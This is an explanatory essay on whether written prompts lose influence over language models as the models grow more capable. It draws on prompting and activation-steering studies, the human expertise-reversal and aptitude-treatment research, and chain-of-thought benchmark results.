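# Does prompt-level steerability decline as language models become more capable?

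## What it would mean for prompts to lose influence

A large language model is a program that continues text. Its developer trains it on a very large body of writing to set its weights, the billions of numbers that determine what it computes for any input. Most users don't change those weights and only give the model text, called a prompt. Prompt-level steerability is how far a prompt moves the model's behaviour towards what the writer intended, with the weights unchanged.

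Research on human learners gives one reason to suspect that prompts lose influence as models become more capable. Guidance that helps a novice can hinder someone who already knows the subject, which psychologists call the expertise reversal effect. If language models behave similarly, written instructions would matter less with each stronger generation, possibly including the safety rules that companies put in prompts. But "matter less" can mean several things, and an experiment that settles one may leave the others open.

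### Kinds of instruction

A chat model receives its prompt as a list of messages, each labeled with its source. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's public description of how its models should behave, ranks those sources. Messages from OpenAI outrank messages from an application's developer, which in turn outrank the user's. Text from a web page or a tool has no authority by default. Other companies and most researchers use the term "system prompt" for the instructions that a developer or deployer places before the conversation and intends to outrank the user's. These can be mundane, such as an instruction Lawfare quotes from the system prompt of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 to leave out bullet points and headers when a person asks for minimal formatting.

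Models learn the ranking in training, and they can learn it imperfectly. OpenAI, for example, acknowledges that its production models do not yet fully match the document.

Two other kinds of instruction matter for this question. A guardrail instruction is a rule, such as "do not cheat", meant to forbid or require some conduct whether or not it improves the model's answers. A reasoning scaffold, such as "think step by step", tells the model how to work through a problem and is meant to improve its answers. Either can appear in a system prompt or a user's message.

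### Prompts, weights and activations

Text enters a model as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The model is a stack of layers, and at each layer it holds a list of numbers for every token, called an activation. An operation called attention lets each position in the text draw on the positions before it. A single attention unit, or head, produces a weighted average:

output = Σ aⱼvⱼ / Σ aⱼ, where aⱼ = exp(q·kⱼ / √d)

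Here vⱼ is the information at position j, kⱼ is a key computed from that position, q is a query computed from the current position, and d is the length of the query and key. The better a key matches the query, the more weight its position gets. An added instruction adds terms to both sums that every later token can use, so a sentence at the start of a conversation can still affect an answer much later. The formula does not mark the sentence as a command. Its effect depends on what the model has learned in training to do with such sentences, which is why *The Prompt Report* (2024), a survey of prompting techniques, describes these systems as "being cajoled, not programmed".

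Some instructions change a model's internal computation much more than others. In *The System Prompt Illusion*, Usama and Chang (2026) ran 17 models on the same 100 queries with and without each of 20 system prompts, and counted the share of layers whose activations changed appreciably. Persona prompts altered about 50% of layers on average. Safety prompts altered about 7%, statistically no different from a near-empty prompt, although a simple classifier could still identify the kind of prompt from any layer. The gap may partly reflect the choice of queries, which were ordinary ones about facts, reasoning and creative writing. A rule about refusing harmful requests gives a model little reason to answer those differently.

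The main alternative to prompting is changing the model's weights. A developer trains the model further on chosen examples, and the resulting behaviour then appears without a reminder in the prompt. Anthropic both trains and prompts Claude. Willison (2026) noted in *Claude's new constitution* that the document of values used in training runs to over 35,000 tokens, more than ten times the length of the published Opus 4.5 system prompt.

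A third method, activation steering, changes a model's activations as it runs without changing its weights, typically by adding a direction that researchers have associated with some concept. *One Token Can Be Enough* (Zhu and Zhu, 2026) explains that a prompt adds new token representations, while activation steering modifies existing ones. The paper proves that, under certain conditions, modifying one existing token has exactly the same effect on the output of one attention head as adding a prompt token. The proof covers a single layer with everything else held fixed, so it does not show that the two methods are interchangeable. *Steer Like the LLM* (Heyman and Vandeputte, 2026) found that they differ in practice, because prompts strongly affect some tokens and barely affect others, a pattern that popular steering methods do not follow.

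Prompting is also still stronger overall than activation steering. Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Does Steering Break Your Model?*, compared 23 methods on two sizes of Google's Gemma 2 and found that any activation method that expressed the target concept better than prompting also did more damage to fluency, task scores and safety. *How Controllable Are Large Language Models?* (2026) also reports that prompting is stronger, except for the broadest kind of target, where activation steering can match or beat it.

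The distinction matters because people commonly use "steering" for both methods, and claims that steering fails on large models are usually about activations. In an informal test on Gemma 3, the forum post *Steering Might Stop Working Soon* found that larger models became incoherent before an added direction could make them commit a factual error. Commenters objected that the test used the crudest form of the method. More careful studies show no single trend. *Activation Steering for Synthetic Data Generation* (2026) found the 7-billion-parameter OLMo model easier to steer well than the 32-billion one in 8 of 16 configurations, and harder in 2. *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026) found that among the much smaller Pythia models, the number of steerable concepts rose with size, from 5 to 9 of 23. *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?* (2026) found that steering still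 had a positive effect in every model it tested between 24 and 72 billion parameters.

None of this carries over to prompts, and one experiment suggests that a model can be harder to steer through its activations yet easier to steer through prompts. In *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026) altered five models' activations to push them towards an irrelevant topic mid-answer. Llama-3.3-70B, the largest, restarted and improved its answer in 3.8% of responses, while the smaller models did so in under 1%. When the researchers added a written instruction to get back on track after any drift, the share of responses in which the 70B model restarted rose from 7.4% to 31.7%. The instruction had more effect on larger models, so the model that best resisted activation steering also responded most to the prompt. McKenzie and colleagues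 acknowledge that the instruction may simply have made restart phrases more likely.

### Three quantities

Experiments on prompts measure at least three things. One is performance gain, the task score with an instruction minus the score without it. Another is compliance, the share of cases in which the model follows the instruction, whether or not that raises its score. A third is behavioural shift, the difference in how often a behaviour occurs under two prompts.

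They can differ widely. Suppose a bookkeeping firm tells two models to check every sum by working backwards and to show the check.

| | Older model | Newer model |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers without the instruction | 60% | 98% |
| Correct answers with it | 75% | 98% |
| Performance gain | 15 points | 0 points |
| Shows a check without the instruction | 5% | 90% |
| Shows a check with it (compliance) | 80% | 100% |
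| Behavioural shift | 75 points | 10 points |

The instruction no longer raises the newer model's score, although the model obeys it every time. Someone who looks only at the first block of figures would conclude that the prompt has lost influence, when by the compliance measure it has gained some. The small behavioural shift also understates the prompt's influence, because the newer model already does most of what the firm wants without being told. If the firm compared "show a check" with "do not show a check", and the model obeyed both, the shift would be 100 points.

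All of these comparisons can use the same notation. Let Y be whatever the experimenter measures, such as accuracy or the rate of some behaviour. The effect of an instruction is then

E = Y(with) − Y(without)

and the question is how E changes as capability rises. Compliance is the first term alone, when Y is the rate at which the model does as the instruction says. E can shrink for two quite different reasons. Y(without) may rise, because the stronger model now does unprompted what the instruction used to elicit. Or Y(with) may fall, because the model follows the instruction less, or follows it to its own cost. Only in the second case has the writer lost anything, and only when E drops below zero for the stronger model does the pattern resemble expertise reversal.

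OpenAI describes a case of the first kind in *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026): the specification used to advise models to show their work before answering hard calculations, but current models learn to do so through training. The company still expects explicit rules to matter more as models improve, because intelligence alone does not settle which trade-offs people want. This reasoning supports the need for rules but does not show whether models will obey them.

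The measured effect of prompts does not always shrink as models become more capable. The benchmark study *One Battle After Another* (2025) tested how well models keep to a user's instructions over many turns, with and without a system prompt that explained the task. Removing the prompt hurt the best model, Gemini-3-pro, the most. Its robustness score fell by more than 9%, compared with 3% for DeepSeek-V3.2. The pattern can also differ between kinds of prompt text within one experiment. *An Empirical Study on the Effects of System Prompts in Instruction-Tuned Models* (2026) found that larger code-writing models changed their behaviour more as the system prompt grew more specific, but in Java they more often did best with no worked examples.

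### How the measure can change the verdict

Strong models score close to the maximum, so they have little headroom, which is the gap between a model's unaided score and the best possible score. Suppose an instruction lifts a weak model from 50% to 70% and a strong one from 95% to 97%. The strong model's gain is a tenth as large in points (2 rather than 20), but the instruction removes 40% of the errors in both cases, since it corrects 20 of the weak model's 50 errors per hundred questions and 2 of the strong model's 5. If the strong model had instead reached 98%, the instruction would have removed 60% of its errors, a larger share than for the weak model despite the smaller gain in points.

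The better measure depends on the purpose. A firm that pays for each wrong answer cares about the percentage-point gain, since avoiding 20 errors per hundred answers saves more money than avoiding 2. The share of errors removed is usually more informative about whether the model still uses the instruction, but it becomes unstable when accuracy is near its ceiling, where one or two questions can change it substantially.

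The definition of a correct answer can also affect how much influence a prompt appears to have. *Prompting Science Report 1* (Meincke, Mollick and colleagues, 2025) tested two OpenAI models from 2024, GPT-4o and the smaller GPT-4o-mini, on 198 graduate-level science questions, asking each question 100 times under each prompt. It counted a question as passed under three standards: all 100 answers right, at least 90 right, or at least 51 right. One comparison removed a sentence that told the model how to format its answer. The figures below give the gain from including that sentence, in percentage points.

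| Standard for passing a question | GPT-4o | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|
| 100 of 100 correct | +8.6 | +12.1 |
| At least 90 correct | +5.6 | +10.1 |
| At least 51 correct | +1.5 | −1.5 |

Under the strictest standard, the sentence clearly helps both models and seems to help the weaker one more. Under the majority standard, it has no detectable effect on either. A researcher with only the top row might report that formatting instructions become less valuable as models become more capable, but would have no basis for that claim with only the bottom row. Even the top row is weak evidence of a decline, because the uncertainty ranges of the two gains overlap widely and the two models' scores with the sentence differed by half a point.

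Averages can also hide effects. Meincke and colleagues also compared "Please answer the following question" with "I order you to answer the following question". On one question the polite wording raised GPT-4o's success rate by 61 points, and on another it lowered the rate by 63. These differences nearly cancelled across the whole set, so the choice of wording had almost no effect on the model's overall score.

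### Steering as distance, and what users can reach

Many instructions ask for something that a single score cannot capture. Chang, Schnabel and colleagues (2026), in *A Course Correction in Steerability Evaluation*, treat a request to rewrite a text as a journey through a space of goals. Each dimension is a measurable attribute of the text, such as reading difficulty or formality, on a scale from 0 to 1. The source text sits at a point z₀, the user wants to arrive at z\*, and the model's rewrite lands at ẑ. The steering error is the straight-line distance between z\* and ẑ. It has two parts:

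- Miscalibration is the part of the error that lies along the requested direction, divided by the distance requested. It records going too far or not far enough.
- Side effects are the part at right angles to the request, divided by the distance the text actually moved. They record changes that nobody asked for.

Suppose a text scores 0.4 for both difficulty and formality. The user wants to raise its difficulty to 0.7 without making it more formal. The model returns a version that scores 0.6 on both. Difficulty rose 0.1 less than the requested 0.3, so miscalibration is 0.33. Formality rose by 0.2 and the total movement was 0.28, so side effects are 0.71. The steering error is 0.22.

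Chang and colleagues applied this to real models with four attributes and found that larger models came closer to the amount of change the user wanted but were hardly better at leaving other attributes alone. Between the 8-billion and 70-billion versions of Llama 3.1, median miscalibration fell from 0.667 to 0.455. Side effects stayed high, and the best Llama model still scored 0.718. When asked only to make text harder to read, Llama-3.3-70B tended to make it more formal too. Some of the remaining miscalibration may come from the prompts, which used words like "slightly" and "much" that don't specify an exact amount.

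Rewording the request helped the 8B model about as much as moving to the 70B model did. More specific instructions, without a warning to change nothing else, cut its miscalibration to 0.444 but did little to reduce side effects. Drawing several rewrites and keeping the one closest to the target worked better. With only four draws, the 8B model had a lower steering error than any model in the study had with one. The 8B model could already produce good rewrites, but the prompt alone was not enough to elicit them.

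Vafa, Bentley and colleagues (2025), in *What's Producible May Not Be Reachable*, build their whole framework on that difference between what a model can produce and what a user can get it to produce. They split a user's total shortfall in two:

best possible result − result obtained = (best possible − best the model can produce) + (best the model can produce − result obtained)

The first bracket is the producibility gap and the second is the steerability gap. To measure the steerability gap alone, they sampled an output from a model, showed it to people and asked them to prompt the same model to reproduce it. This ensured that the model could produce the target. In the language-model part of the study, the targets were rewritten news headlines, and raters were very satisfied with only 17% of the attempts. Participants could not use words that the rewrite had added to the headline, which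 made the task harder than most everyday prompting.

Under this definition, a model that can produce only one output is perfectly steerable, because every user gets the best it can do. A more capable model can also count as less steerable. Suppose an old model can produce results worth up to 6 and a user obtains 5, so the steerability gap is 1. If a new model can reach 9 and the same user obtains 7, the user is better off, but the gap has doubled. A widening gap can therefore mean that models have gained abilities faster than people have learned to ask for them, without any instruction becoming less effective.

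### What counts as a more capable model

Every version of the question requires ranking models by capability, which researchers commonly do in one of two ways. They can compare sizes within a family, such as Qwen 2.5 at 7 and 72 billion parameters, where the developer and general training recipe stay roughly the same. Or they can rank models from different families by benchmark score. The second approach covers a much wider range of ability, but higher-ranked models also tend to be newer, come from different companies and have different training. Many are reasoning models, which produce a long chain of reasoning before they answer, without being prompted to. Any of these differences could change how a model responds to a prompt.

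Measurements by Usama and Chang show how serious the confound is. In the Qwen 2.5 family, the share of layers that system prompts altered rose from 3.6% at 1.5 billion parameters to 18.8% at 14 billion, then levelled off at about 20%. In the LLaMA family it kept rising, from 35.7% at 3 billion to 64.2% at 70 billion, although the 8-billion model in that series was Nemotron-Nano, a derivative with extra training in reasoning. In Gemma, the share rose from 33.3% in the first-generation 2-billion model to 46.2% in the second-generation model of the same size, but was 45.2% in the second-generation 9-billion model, so it changed more between generations than with a more than fourfold increase in size. OLMo-2 had the highest share, 68.8%, with only 7 billion parameters. A trend line through all these models, ranked by general ability, would mostly reflect differences between developers.

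Comparisons within a model family have fewer confounds, but they indicate only the effect of size under one training recipe. Much of the progress between generations comes from changes in the recipe.

Even the condition without an instruction differs from model to model. *Revisiting the Reliability of Language Models in Instruction-Following* (2025) notes that Qwen 2.5 models come with a default system prompt, while the developers of the later reasoning models DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3 specify none and recommend leaving it empty. These defaults also tended to give the best instruction-following. Deleting the system prompt to measure Y(without) therefore removes part of Qwen 2.5's normal setup but leaves Qwen3 as its developer intended.

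## What research on human learners found

Psychologists studied how the same instruction affects different people long before anyone prompted a language model. They call it an aptitude-treatment interaction (ATI) when a treatment's effect changes in size or sign with some characteristic of the person treated. Expertise reversal is an ATI in which the effect of guidance depends on the learner's prior knowledge. ATIs have often failed to replicate, which affects how much we can rely on the analogy between human learners and models.

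### Aptitudes and treatments

The serious search for these interactions began with Cronbach's (1957) presidential address to the American Psychological Association, *The Two Disciplines of Scientific Psychology*. Cronbach complained that the field had split between experimenters, who compared treatments and dismissed differences between people as error, and psychologists who built aptitude tests, who studied differences between people and disregarded differences between treatments. To improve a school, an experimenter would look for the teaching method with the best average result, and a tester would look for the pupils who do best under the existing method. Neither would notice if one method suited some pupils and a second method suited the rest, in which case the school would do better to teach each group with the method that suits it.

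Cronbach's example was a study in Vienna by Wolfgang Böhm, who showed children a sound film while matched groups read the soundtrack as text. Average comprehension was almost the same, but scores on a general mental test correlated 0.77 with understanding the film and only 0.30 with understanding the text. If scores were about equally spread in both groups, brighter children understood more from the film and the others understood more from the text, and these differences cancelled out in the averages.

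A regression with an interaction term expresses this:

Y = b₀ + b₁A + b₂T + b₃AT + error

Y is the outcome, A is the person's aptitude, and T is 1 for people who receive the treatment and 0 for those who don't. Subtracting the second case from the first gives the expected effect of the treatment on a person with aptitude A:

E(A) = b₂ + b₃A

This is still E, the outcome with an instruction minus the outcome without it, but written as a function of capability. If b₃ is zero, everyone gains equally. If b₂ is positive and b₃ is negative, the gain shrinks as aptitude rises and reaches zero at A = −b₂/b₃. If that point lies within the range of people studied, the treatment helps those below it and harms those above it, which is called a crossover (or disordinal) interaction. Otherwise, the treatment helps everyone by different amounts, and the interaction is ordinal.

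Suppose pupils have aptitude scores from 0 to 100, and a teacher considers adding worked solutions to two courses.

| | Course 1 | Course 2 |
|---|---|---|
| b₂ | 24 | 24 |
| b₃ | −0.2 | −0.4 |
| Gain for a pupil with A = 20 | +20 | +16 |
| Gain for a pupil with A = 90 | +6 | −12 |
| Aptitude at which the gain is zero | 120 (no such pupil) | 60 |

In the first course the teacher should give the solutions to everyone, and in the second only to pupils who score below 60.

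A crossover is also stronger evidence than other interactions, which can disappear when the measurement scale changes. No monotonic transformation of the scale (one that keeps all scores in the same order) can remove a crossover (Wagenmakers, Krypotos and colleagues, 2012). The instruction in the earlier example removed 40% of the errors of both a weak and a strong model, so the interaction that appears in percentage points vanishes on a logarithmic scale of error rates. If the strong model had instead dropped from 95% to 93%, no such rescaling could turn the loss into a gain. Rohrer and Arslan, in *Precise Answers to Vague Questions*, point out that psychological theories often invoke interactions without being specific enough to determine which scale to use. The claim that prompts matter less for stronger models has the same problem.

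Richard Snow, who worked with Cronbach for years, dismissed the distinction between crossing (disordinal) and non-crossing (ordinal) interactions as unimportant for future research. In *Research on Aptitudes* (1976), he argued that ordinal interactions have the same theoretical implications as disordinal ones, and can have similar practical implications once costs are considered. For example, a school might reasonably withhold an expensive treatment from pupils who would gain only a little from it.

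Whether the lines cross can also depend on who took part. Smith and Sechrest (1991), in *Treatment of Aptitude × Treatment Interactions*, describe two therapies that work equally well when the therapist has two years of experience, while one is superior when the therapist has four. Had the study included beginners, the other therapy might have come out ahead. They also warn against trusting a straight line through two points, since lines of almost any shape can connect them. Both cautions apply to an experiment with one older and one newer model. A gain that shrinks between them might turn into a loss with the next model or level off above zero.

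### Cronbach's search and his doubts

In his 1957 program, Cronbach assumed that useful ATIs existed. He and Snow spent about ten years looking for them and published the results in 1977 as *Aptitudes and Instructional Methods*. They defined aptitude as any characteristic that predicts a person's success under a given treatment, so anxiety counted as well as intelligence. Snow remarked that even height is an aptitude for basketball. They hoped to find rules that would assign, for example, students with high verbal and low spatial ability to one method and students with the opposite profile to another.

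Few such rules held up across studies. *Lee J. Cronbach*, a memoir by his former student Shavelson (2009), quotes Cronbach's later verdict that "almost no ATI [aptitude-treatment interaction] effects were confirmed by multiple studies". For instance, a test of spatial ability might or might not predict how well students learned from diagram-heavy instruction. Snow's 1976 account is less bleak. He wrote that he and Cronbach had concluded that ATIs clearly exist and that some findings replicate, but that few were well understood and none was ready for use in teaching.

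The strongest interactions involved general ability. Students of above-average ability benefited from instruction that left them to organize and interpret much of the material, while those below average benefited from a highly structured environment. This resembles what later researchers called expertise reversal, except that expertise reversal concerns knowledge of a subject rather than general ability.

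Two studies that Snow reviewed show why the findings were so hard to pin down. In the first, Penelope Peterson had one teacher give a two-week unit to four high-school classes, 94 students in all, varying how much structure the teacher imposed and how much the students participated. Which style suited a student depended on the combination of ability and anxiety, not on either alone. The style with little structure and little participation was by far the best for students who were able and calm or less able and anxious, and by far the worst for students who were high on both traits or low on both. Peterson then compared these results with seven other classes whose teachers kept their natural styles, and only some of those classes fitted the predictions.

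In the second study, Andrew Porteus followed 56 students for a year through courses in economics and educational philosophy, each with a teacher-centered and a student-centered section. Peterson's pattern was striking on the first economics test and faded afterwards. In educational philosophy, it was absent from the first test and strongest on the final essay. An older finding, that independent-minded students do better when given freedom and conforming students do better when given direction, held on only one economics test. One likely reason is that the teacher, unwilling to let students fail, gave the student-centered sections more direction as the year went on, which made the two treatments more alike.

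Each additional factor makes the problem worse. If treatment, ability, anxiety, subject and teacher all matter, there are 26 possible interactions among them, and any of the higher-order ones could overturn a simple pattern between two factors. Cronbach compared this to a hall of mirrors in his 1975 paper *Beyond the Two Disciplines of Scientific Psychology*. He had also come to think that some interactions depended on their setting and that findings about people went out of date as society changed. In 1957 he had wanted psychologists to build a network of laws that would permit prediction, but by 1975 he wrote that "we cannot store up generalizations and constructs for ultimate assembly into a network".

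Some of the failures to find interactions probably reflect weak studies. Cronbach and Snow recommended about 100 people per treatment, but Smith and Sechrest, reviewing psychotherapy, cite a fairly representative trial that divided 116 patients among four conditions. The usual statistical methods also test for interactions only in the variation left over after average effects, which makes interactions harder to detect. But Smith and Sechrest take seriously the possibility that interactions are rare. Larger projects did not always find them either. Shavelson describes a major study of job performance in the American military in which a test of general ability predicted performance whatever the job, and the hoped-for matches between particular people and particular jobs did not appear.

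Sample size is a problem for research on models too, though it is easy to miss. An experiment that asks two models 10,000 questions each can estimate each model's gain very precisely, but it covers only two levels of capability. Asking more questions does not help separate the effect of capability from the effects of the models' other differences.

### Why guidance can hinder an expert

Research on expertise reversal narrowed the question to knowledge of a particular subject and proposed a mechanism based on cognitive load theory, which the educational psychologist John Sweller began to develop in the 1980s. The theory starts from the limits of working memory, which holds what a person is currently thinking about and has room for only a few unfamiliar items at once. Long-term memory has no comparably tight limit. It stores knowledge as schemas, organized patterns that working memory can treat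 as single items.

A beginner solving 3x + 5 = 20 unaided has to keep in mind the equation, the goal, the permitted moves and the result of each attempt. This may leave little working memory for noticing the general method. A worked example shows the steps, subtracting 5 from both sides and then dividing by 3, so the beginner can concentrate on why each one follows. In the theory's terms, the example reduces extraneous load, the mental effort caused by how material is presented rather than by the material itself.

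With practice, the learner acquires a schema and recognizes the equation as a familiar type with an obvious first move. The worked steps are now redundant, but the learner still has to read each one, match it to a known method and reconcile any differences. *The Expertise Reversal Effect (2003)*, a summary of an influential paper on the subject, explains that redundant information takes up working memory and may distract. The steps that reduced a beginner's load therefore add to an expert's. Kalyuga, in *Expertise Reversal Effect and its Instructional Implications*, stresses that a technique may either lose its effectiveness for more knowledgeable learners or harm them.

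In a 1998 study, Slava Kalyuga, Paul Chandler and John Sweller taught trainees to understand electrical circuits, using either a circuit diagram alone or one with explanations written beside the parts they described. Beginners learned more with the explanations, but as trainees gained experience, they learned more from the diagram alone. Other experiments found the same reversal with worked examples, which taught novices more than solving the problems themselves did, but taught more advanced learners less. One response is to remove the worked steps gradually as a learner improves. Software that adjusts the pace of removal to each student has produced better results than a fixed schedule.

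The evidence for the reversal is stronger than the evidence for this explanation of it. Researchers often measure cognitive load by asking learners to rate a task's difficulty from 1 to 7, and critics doubt that such ratings track the load on working memory. Motivation could also explain the reversal. Learning & the Brain's *One Size Doesn't Fit All*, an article for teachers, notes that a learner who receives a lot of unneeded support may feel less autonomous. Not every form of help becomes a burden. *Rethinking pre-training* (2025) found that a preparatory lesson reduced extraneous load for all learners, although the theory had led researchers to expect a reversal for the more knowledgeable ones.

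### How large the reversal is

The best overall estimate comes from *A cornerstone of adaptivity*, a 2025 meta-analysis by Tetzlaff, Simonsmeier, Peters and Brod, which combined 176 effect sizes from 60 studies with almost 6,000 participants. Learning & the Brain reports the main results as d, the difference between two group averages divided by the standard deviation of the scores.

| Learners | Effect of high support compared with low support |
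|---|---|
| Low prior knowledge | d = 0.505 |
| High prior knowledge | d = −0.428 |

If scores follow a bell curve, a value of 0.505 means that the average novice with high support outscores about 69% of novices with low support. Among knowledgeable learners, the average learner with low support outscores about 67% of those with high support. A ceiling on test scores cannot explain this crossover, because it could shrink the gain from high support but not turn it into a loss.

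The reversal was larger for older students and largest in higher education, although there were few studies of primary schools. It was smaller in languages and the humanities. The averages would be too large if researchers who found no reversal were less likely to publish.

No general cutoff separates low from high prior knowledge, or low from high support, so the averages do not show how much a person must know before guidance starts to do harm. A "high-knowledge" learner in one experiment might count as a novice in another.

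Ability is different from knowledge, and it can have the opposite effect on how much people benefit from support. Whitener (1988), in *The Utility of the Interaction of Aptitude with Instructional Support in Training*, trained 118 people to prepare tax returns with either high or low instructional support. High support helped everyone, but it helped people with high cognitive ability more than those with low ability. The interaction was modest (a standardized coefficient of 0.19, p = 0.043), but it was the opposite of expertise reversal. A plausible reason is that a bright person who knows little about tax still needs guidance and can make better use of it.

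*Domain-specific prior knowledge and learning* (Simonsmeier, Flaig and colleagues, 2021), an earlier meta-analysis of 8,776 effect sizes, gives another reason for caution. It tested whether people who already know more about a subject go on to learn more. Knowledge before instruction had a correlation of 0.534 with knowledge afterwards, so those who started ahead generally stayed ahead. But its correlation with normalized gain, the share of errors removed, was close to zero (−0.059).

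The average correlation was near zero, but results varied widely. The 95% prediction interval, the range in which a new study's correlation would be expected to fall, ran from −0.688 to 0.621. Depending on the setting, more knowledgeable people learned a much larger or much smaller share of what they had left to learn. Simonsmeier and colleagues concluded that this variability rules out general statements about the effect of prior knowledge on learning. The meta-analysis did not compare high and low support, so it doesn't contradict expertise reversal. It does show that prior knowledge alone is not enough to predict how much a person will gain from instruction.

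### How far the analogy carries

Applying these findings to language models means treating capability as aptitude, an instruction as the treatment, and task score as learning, though none of these matches is exact. A more capable model usually knows more and is also better at using what it reads. In people, those two qualities can have opposite effects, since knowledge tends to make guidance redundant while ability helped Whitener's trainees benefit from it. The human evidence therefore does not clearly indicate even whether prompt-level steerability rises or falls as models become more capable.

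Studies of human learners and studies of prompting also measure different outcomes. Experiments on expertise reversal typically give people guidance, take it away and then test what they have learned. A prompt leaves the model's weights unchanged, and researchers measure the model's performance while the prompt is still present. An accountant might learn nothing from a page of worked tax returns and still fill in a return correctly with the page on the desk. Some human research does concern performance. *Educational Implications of Expertise Reversal Effects in Learning and Performance* describes medical students who, in some situations, outperformed experienced practitioners at recalling specific cases. But this compares novices with experts, not experts with and without instructions.

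The proposed mechanism may not carry over to language models. Human working memory holds only a few items, while a language model can draw on thousands of tokens at once. Redundant text could still do some harm, because each additional token adds to the sum in the denominator of the attention formula and so takes some weight away from the others. However, the loss may be negligible, and the formula does not imply that it would be greater for a more capable model. An expert's boredom or loss of autonomy is an even weaker basis for predictions about software.

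A more likely cause of reversal in models is that an instruction replaces a good method with a worse one. A capable model may have a reliable way of solving a problem but follow the prescribed steps anyway, because its training rewarded following instructions. That could be why a detailed prompt helped GPT-4o and hurt GPT-5. If so, GPT-5 would have kept its original score by ignoring the prompt. A prompt might then lower a model's score even when the model follows it perfectly, and the prompt's writer would have as much control over the model as ever.

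The human research provides little evidence about compliance. Experimenters measured what people learned from the material, not whether experts were less willing than novices to follow instructions. The older ATI studies came closest when they compared conforming and independent students, but psychologists treated conformity as a personality trait and measured it separately from ability. The idea of redundancy also does not apply to many guardrail instructions. Someone who has mastered algebra no longer needs to see the steps for solving an equation, but their skill does not make a rule against copying exam answers redundant.

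## Telling a model to think step by step

Chain-of-thought prompting means asking a model to write out its reasoning before it answers, either with a sentence such as "think step by step" or with worked examples. Researchers have tested it since 2022, first on models that struggled with school arithmetic and more recently on models that score almost perfectly in mathematics competitions. Comparing results across these generations can show whether the technique helps less as models improve, as expertise reversal would suggest.

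### A prompt that only large models could use

At first, step-by-step prompting helped more as models became more capable. In *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022) put eight worked examples in the prompt, each with a math question, a few sentences of reasoning and the answer. The examples in the comparison prompt left out the reasoning. The figures below show accuracy on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math word problems. The GPT-3 sizes are estimates.

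| Model | Parameters | Answers only | Written steps | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 350 million | 2.2% | 0.5% | −1.7 |
| GPT-3 | 6.7 billion | 4.0% | 2.4% | −1.6 |
| GPT-3 | 175 billion | 15.6% | 46.9% | +31.3 |
| PaLM | 8 billion | 4.9% | 4.1% | −0.8 |
| PaLM | 62 billion | 9.6% | 29.9% | +20.3 |
| PaLM | 540 billion | 17.9% | 56.9% | +39.0 |

The guidance hurt the weakest models and helped the strongest, which is a crossover interaction in the opposite direction to expertise reversal. The losses on GSM8K are small because the small models scored close to zero without the guidance. On AQuA, a multiple-choice algebra test, a 420-million-parameter model fell from 23.5% to 8.3%, which is worse than guessing. Wei and colleagues noticed that small models wrote fluent but illogical steps and often never reached a usable answer. Similarly, the most able of Whitener's trainees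 gained most from support.

The gain also depended on how much room the model had to improve. PaLM 540B scored 94.1% on one-step problems with or without written steps, but writing out the steps raised its score on multi-step problems from 42.2% to 94.7%.

A few months later, Kojima, Gu and colleagues (2022), in *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners*, got much of the benefit without any examples. Adding "Let's think step by step" after the question raised a large GPT-3 model's accuracy from 17.7% to 78.7% on the multi-step arithmetic problems of MultiArith and from 10.4% to 40.7% on GSM8K. The sentence again did little for small models, and it didn't help the large model with commonsense questions.

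In 2022, the exact wording of a prompt made a large difference to how well a language model did arithmetic. On MultiArith, "Let's think" scored 57.5%, about 21 points below "Let's think step by step", while "Don't think. Just feel." scored 18.8% and "It's a beautiful day" scored 13.1%.

### Why the steps help, and why nobody has to ask for them now

A model runs through its layers once for each token it writes, so an immediate answer allows little computation. If the model writes an intermediate result, every later token can draw on it through attention. In one problem, Wei and colleagues had models work out how many 6-inch pieces can be cut from a 4-foot wire. The 540-billion-parameter PaLM first wrote that 4 feet is 48 inches, then divided by 6 to get 8. The 62-billion-parameter version skipped the conversion, multiplied 4 by 6 and answered 24.

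Written steps help only when they have useful content and come before the answer. When Wei and colleagues had the 137-billion-parameter LaMDA model write a row of dots before its answer, the extra computation alone did not help. The model scored 6.4% on GSM8K, compared with 6.5% with no steps and 14.3% with written reasoning. Reasoning placed after the answer did not help either (6.1%). The need for useful content explains why a model too weak to write correct steps gained nothing from being told to write them.

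This mechanism doesn't require a person to request the steps. *Exstill* (2026) recounts that by the end of 2024, OpenAI had used reinforcement learning to train its o1 models to produce a long chain of reasoning before answering, including trying different strategies and recognizing mistakes. Reinforcement learning makes behaviour more frequent when it earns a reward, such as one for correct answers. The strongest open models now reason by default too. For such a model, Y(without) already includes most of what the instruction used to add.

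### The gain in 2025

*The Decreasing Value of Chain of Thought in Prompting* (Meincke, Mollick and colleagues, 2025), the second Prompting Science Report from the Wharton School, tested how much telling a model to think step by step still helps. The researchers used the same 198 GPQA Diamond science questions as in the first report and asked each one 25 times per prompt. One prompt told the model to answer directly without any explanation or thinking, another told it to think step by step, and a third specified neither. They tested five non-reasoning models (Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 2.0 Flash, Gemini 1.5 Pro, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini) and three reasoning models (o3-mini, o4-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash).

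Telling non-reasoning models to think step by step rather than answer directly generally raised their average accuracy. Gemini 2.0 Flash gained the most, 13.5 points, followed by Claude 3.5 Sonnet with 11.7. GPT-4o-mini gained the least, 4.4 points, which was not statistically significant. Among the reasoning models, o3-mini gained 2.9 points and o4-mini 3.1, while Gemini 2.5 Flash lost 3.3.

Telling models to think step by step often made them less consistent. Meincke and colleagues counted the questions a model answered correctly all 25 times. On this measure, Claude 3.5 Sonnet improved by 10.1 points and GPT-4o did not change significantly, but the other three non-reasoning models declined, with Gemini 1.5 Pro losing 17.2 points. Among the reasoning models, Gemini 2.5 Flash lost 13.1 points on perfect scores and 7.1 points on the share of questions it got right at least 90% of the time.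 The only significant gain for a reasoning model at any of these thresholds was o4-mini's 5.6 points on the share of questions it got right more than half the time.

Written reasoning can raise a model's average accuracy while making it less reliable on questions it already answers correctly. Suppose a model answers an easy question correctly 25 times out of 25 and a hard one 5 times out of 25. With written reasoning, it answers the easy one correctly 23 times and the hard one 15 times. Its average rises from 60% to 76%, but it no longer answers either question correctly every time. The reasoning varies between attempts and sometimes leads the model away from a correct answer it would otherwise have given.

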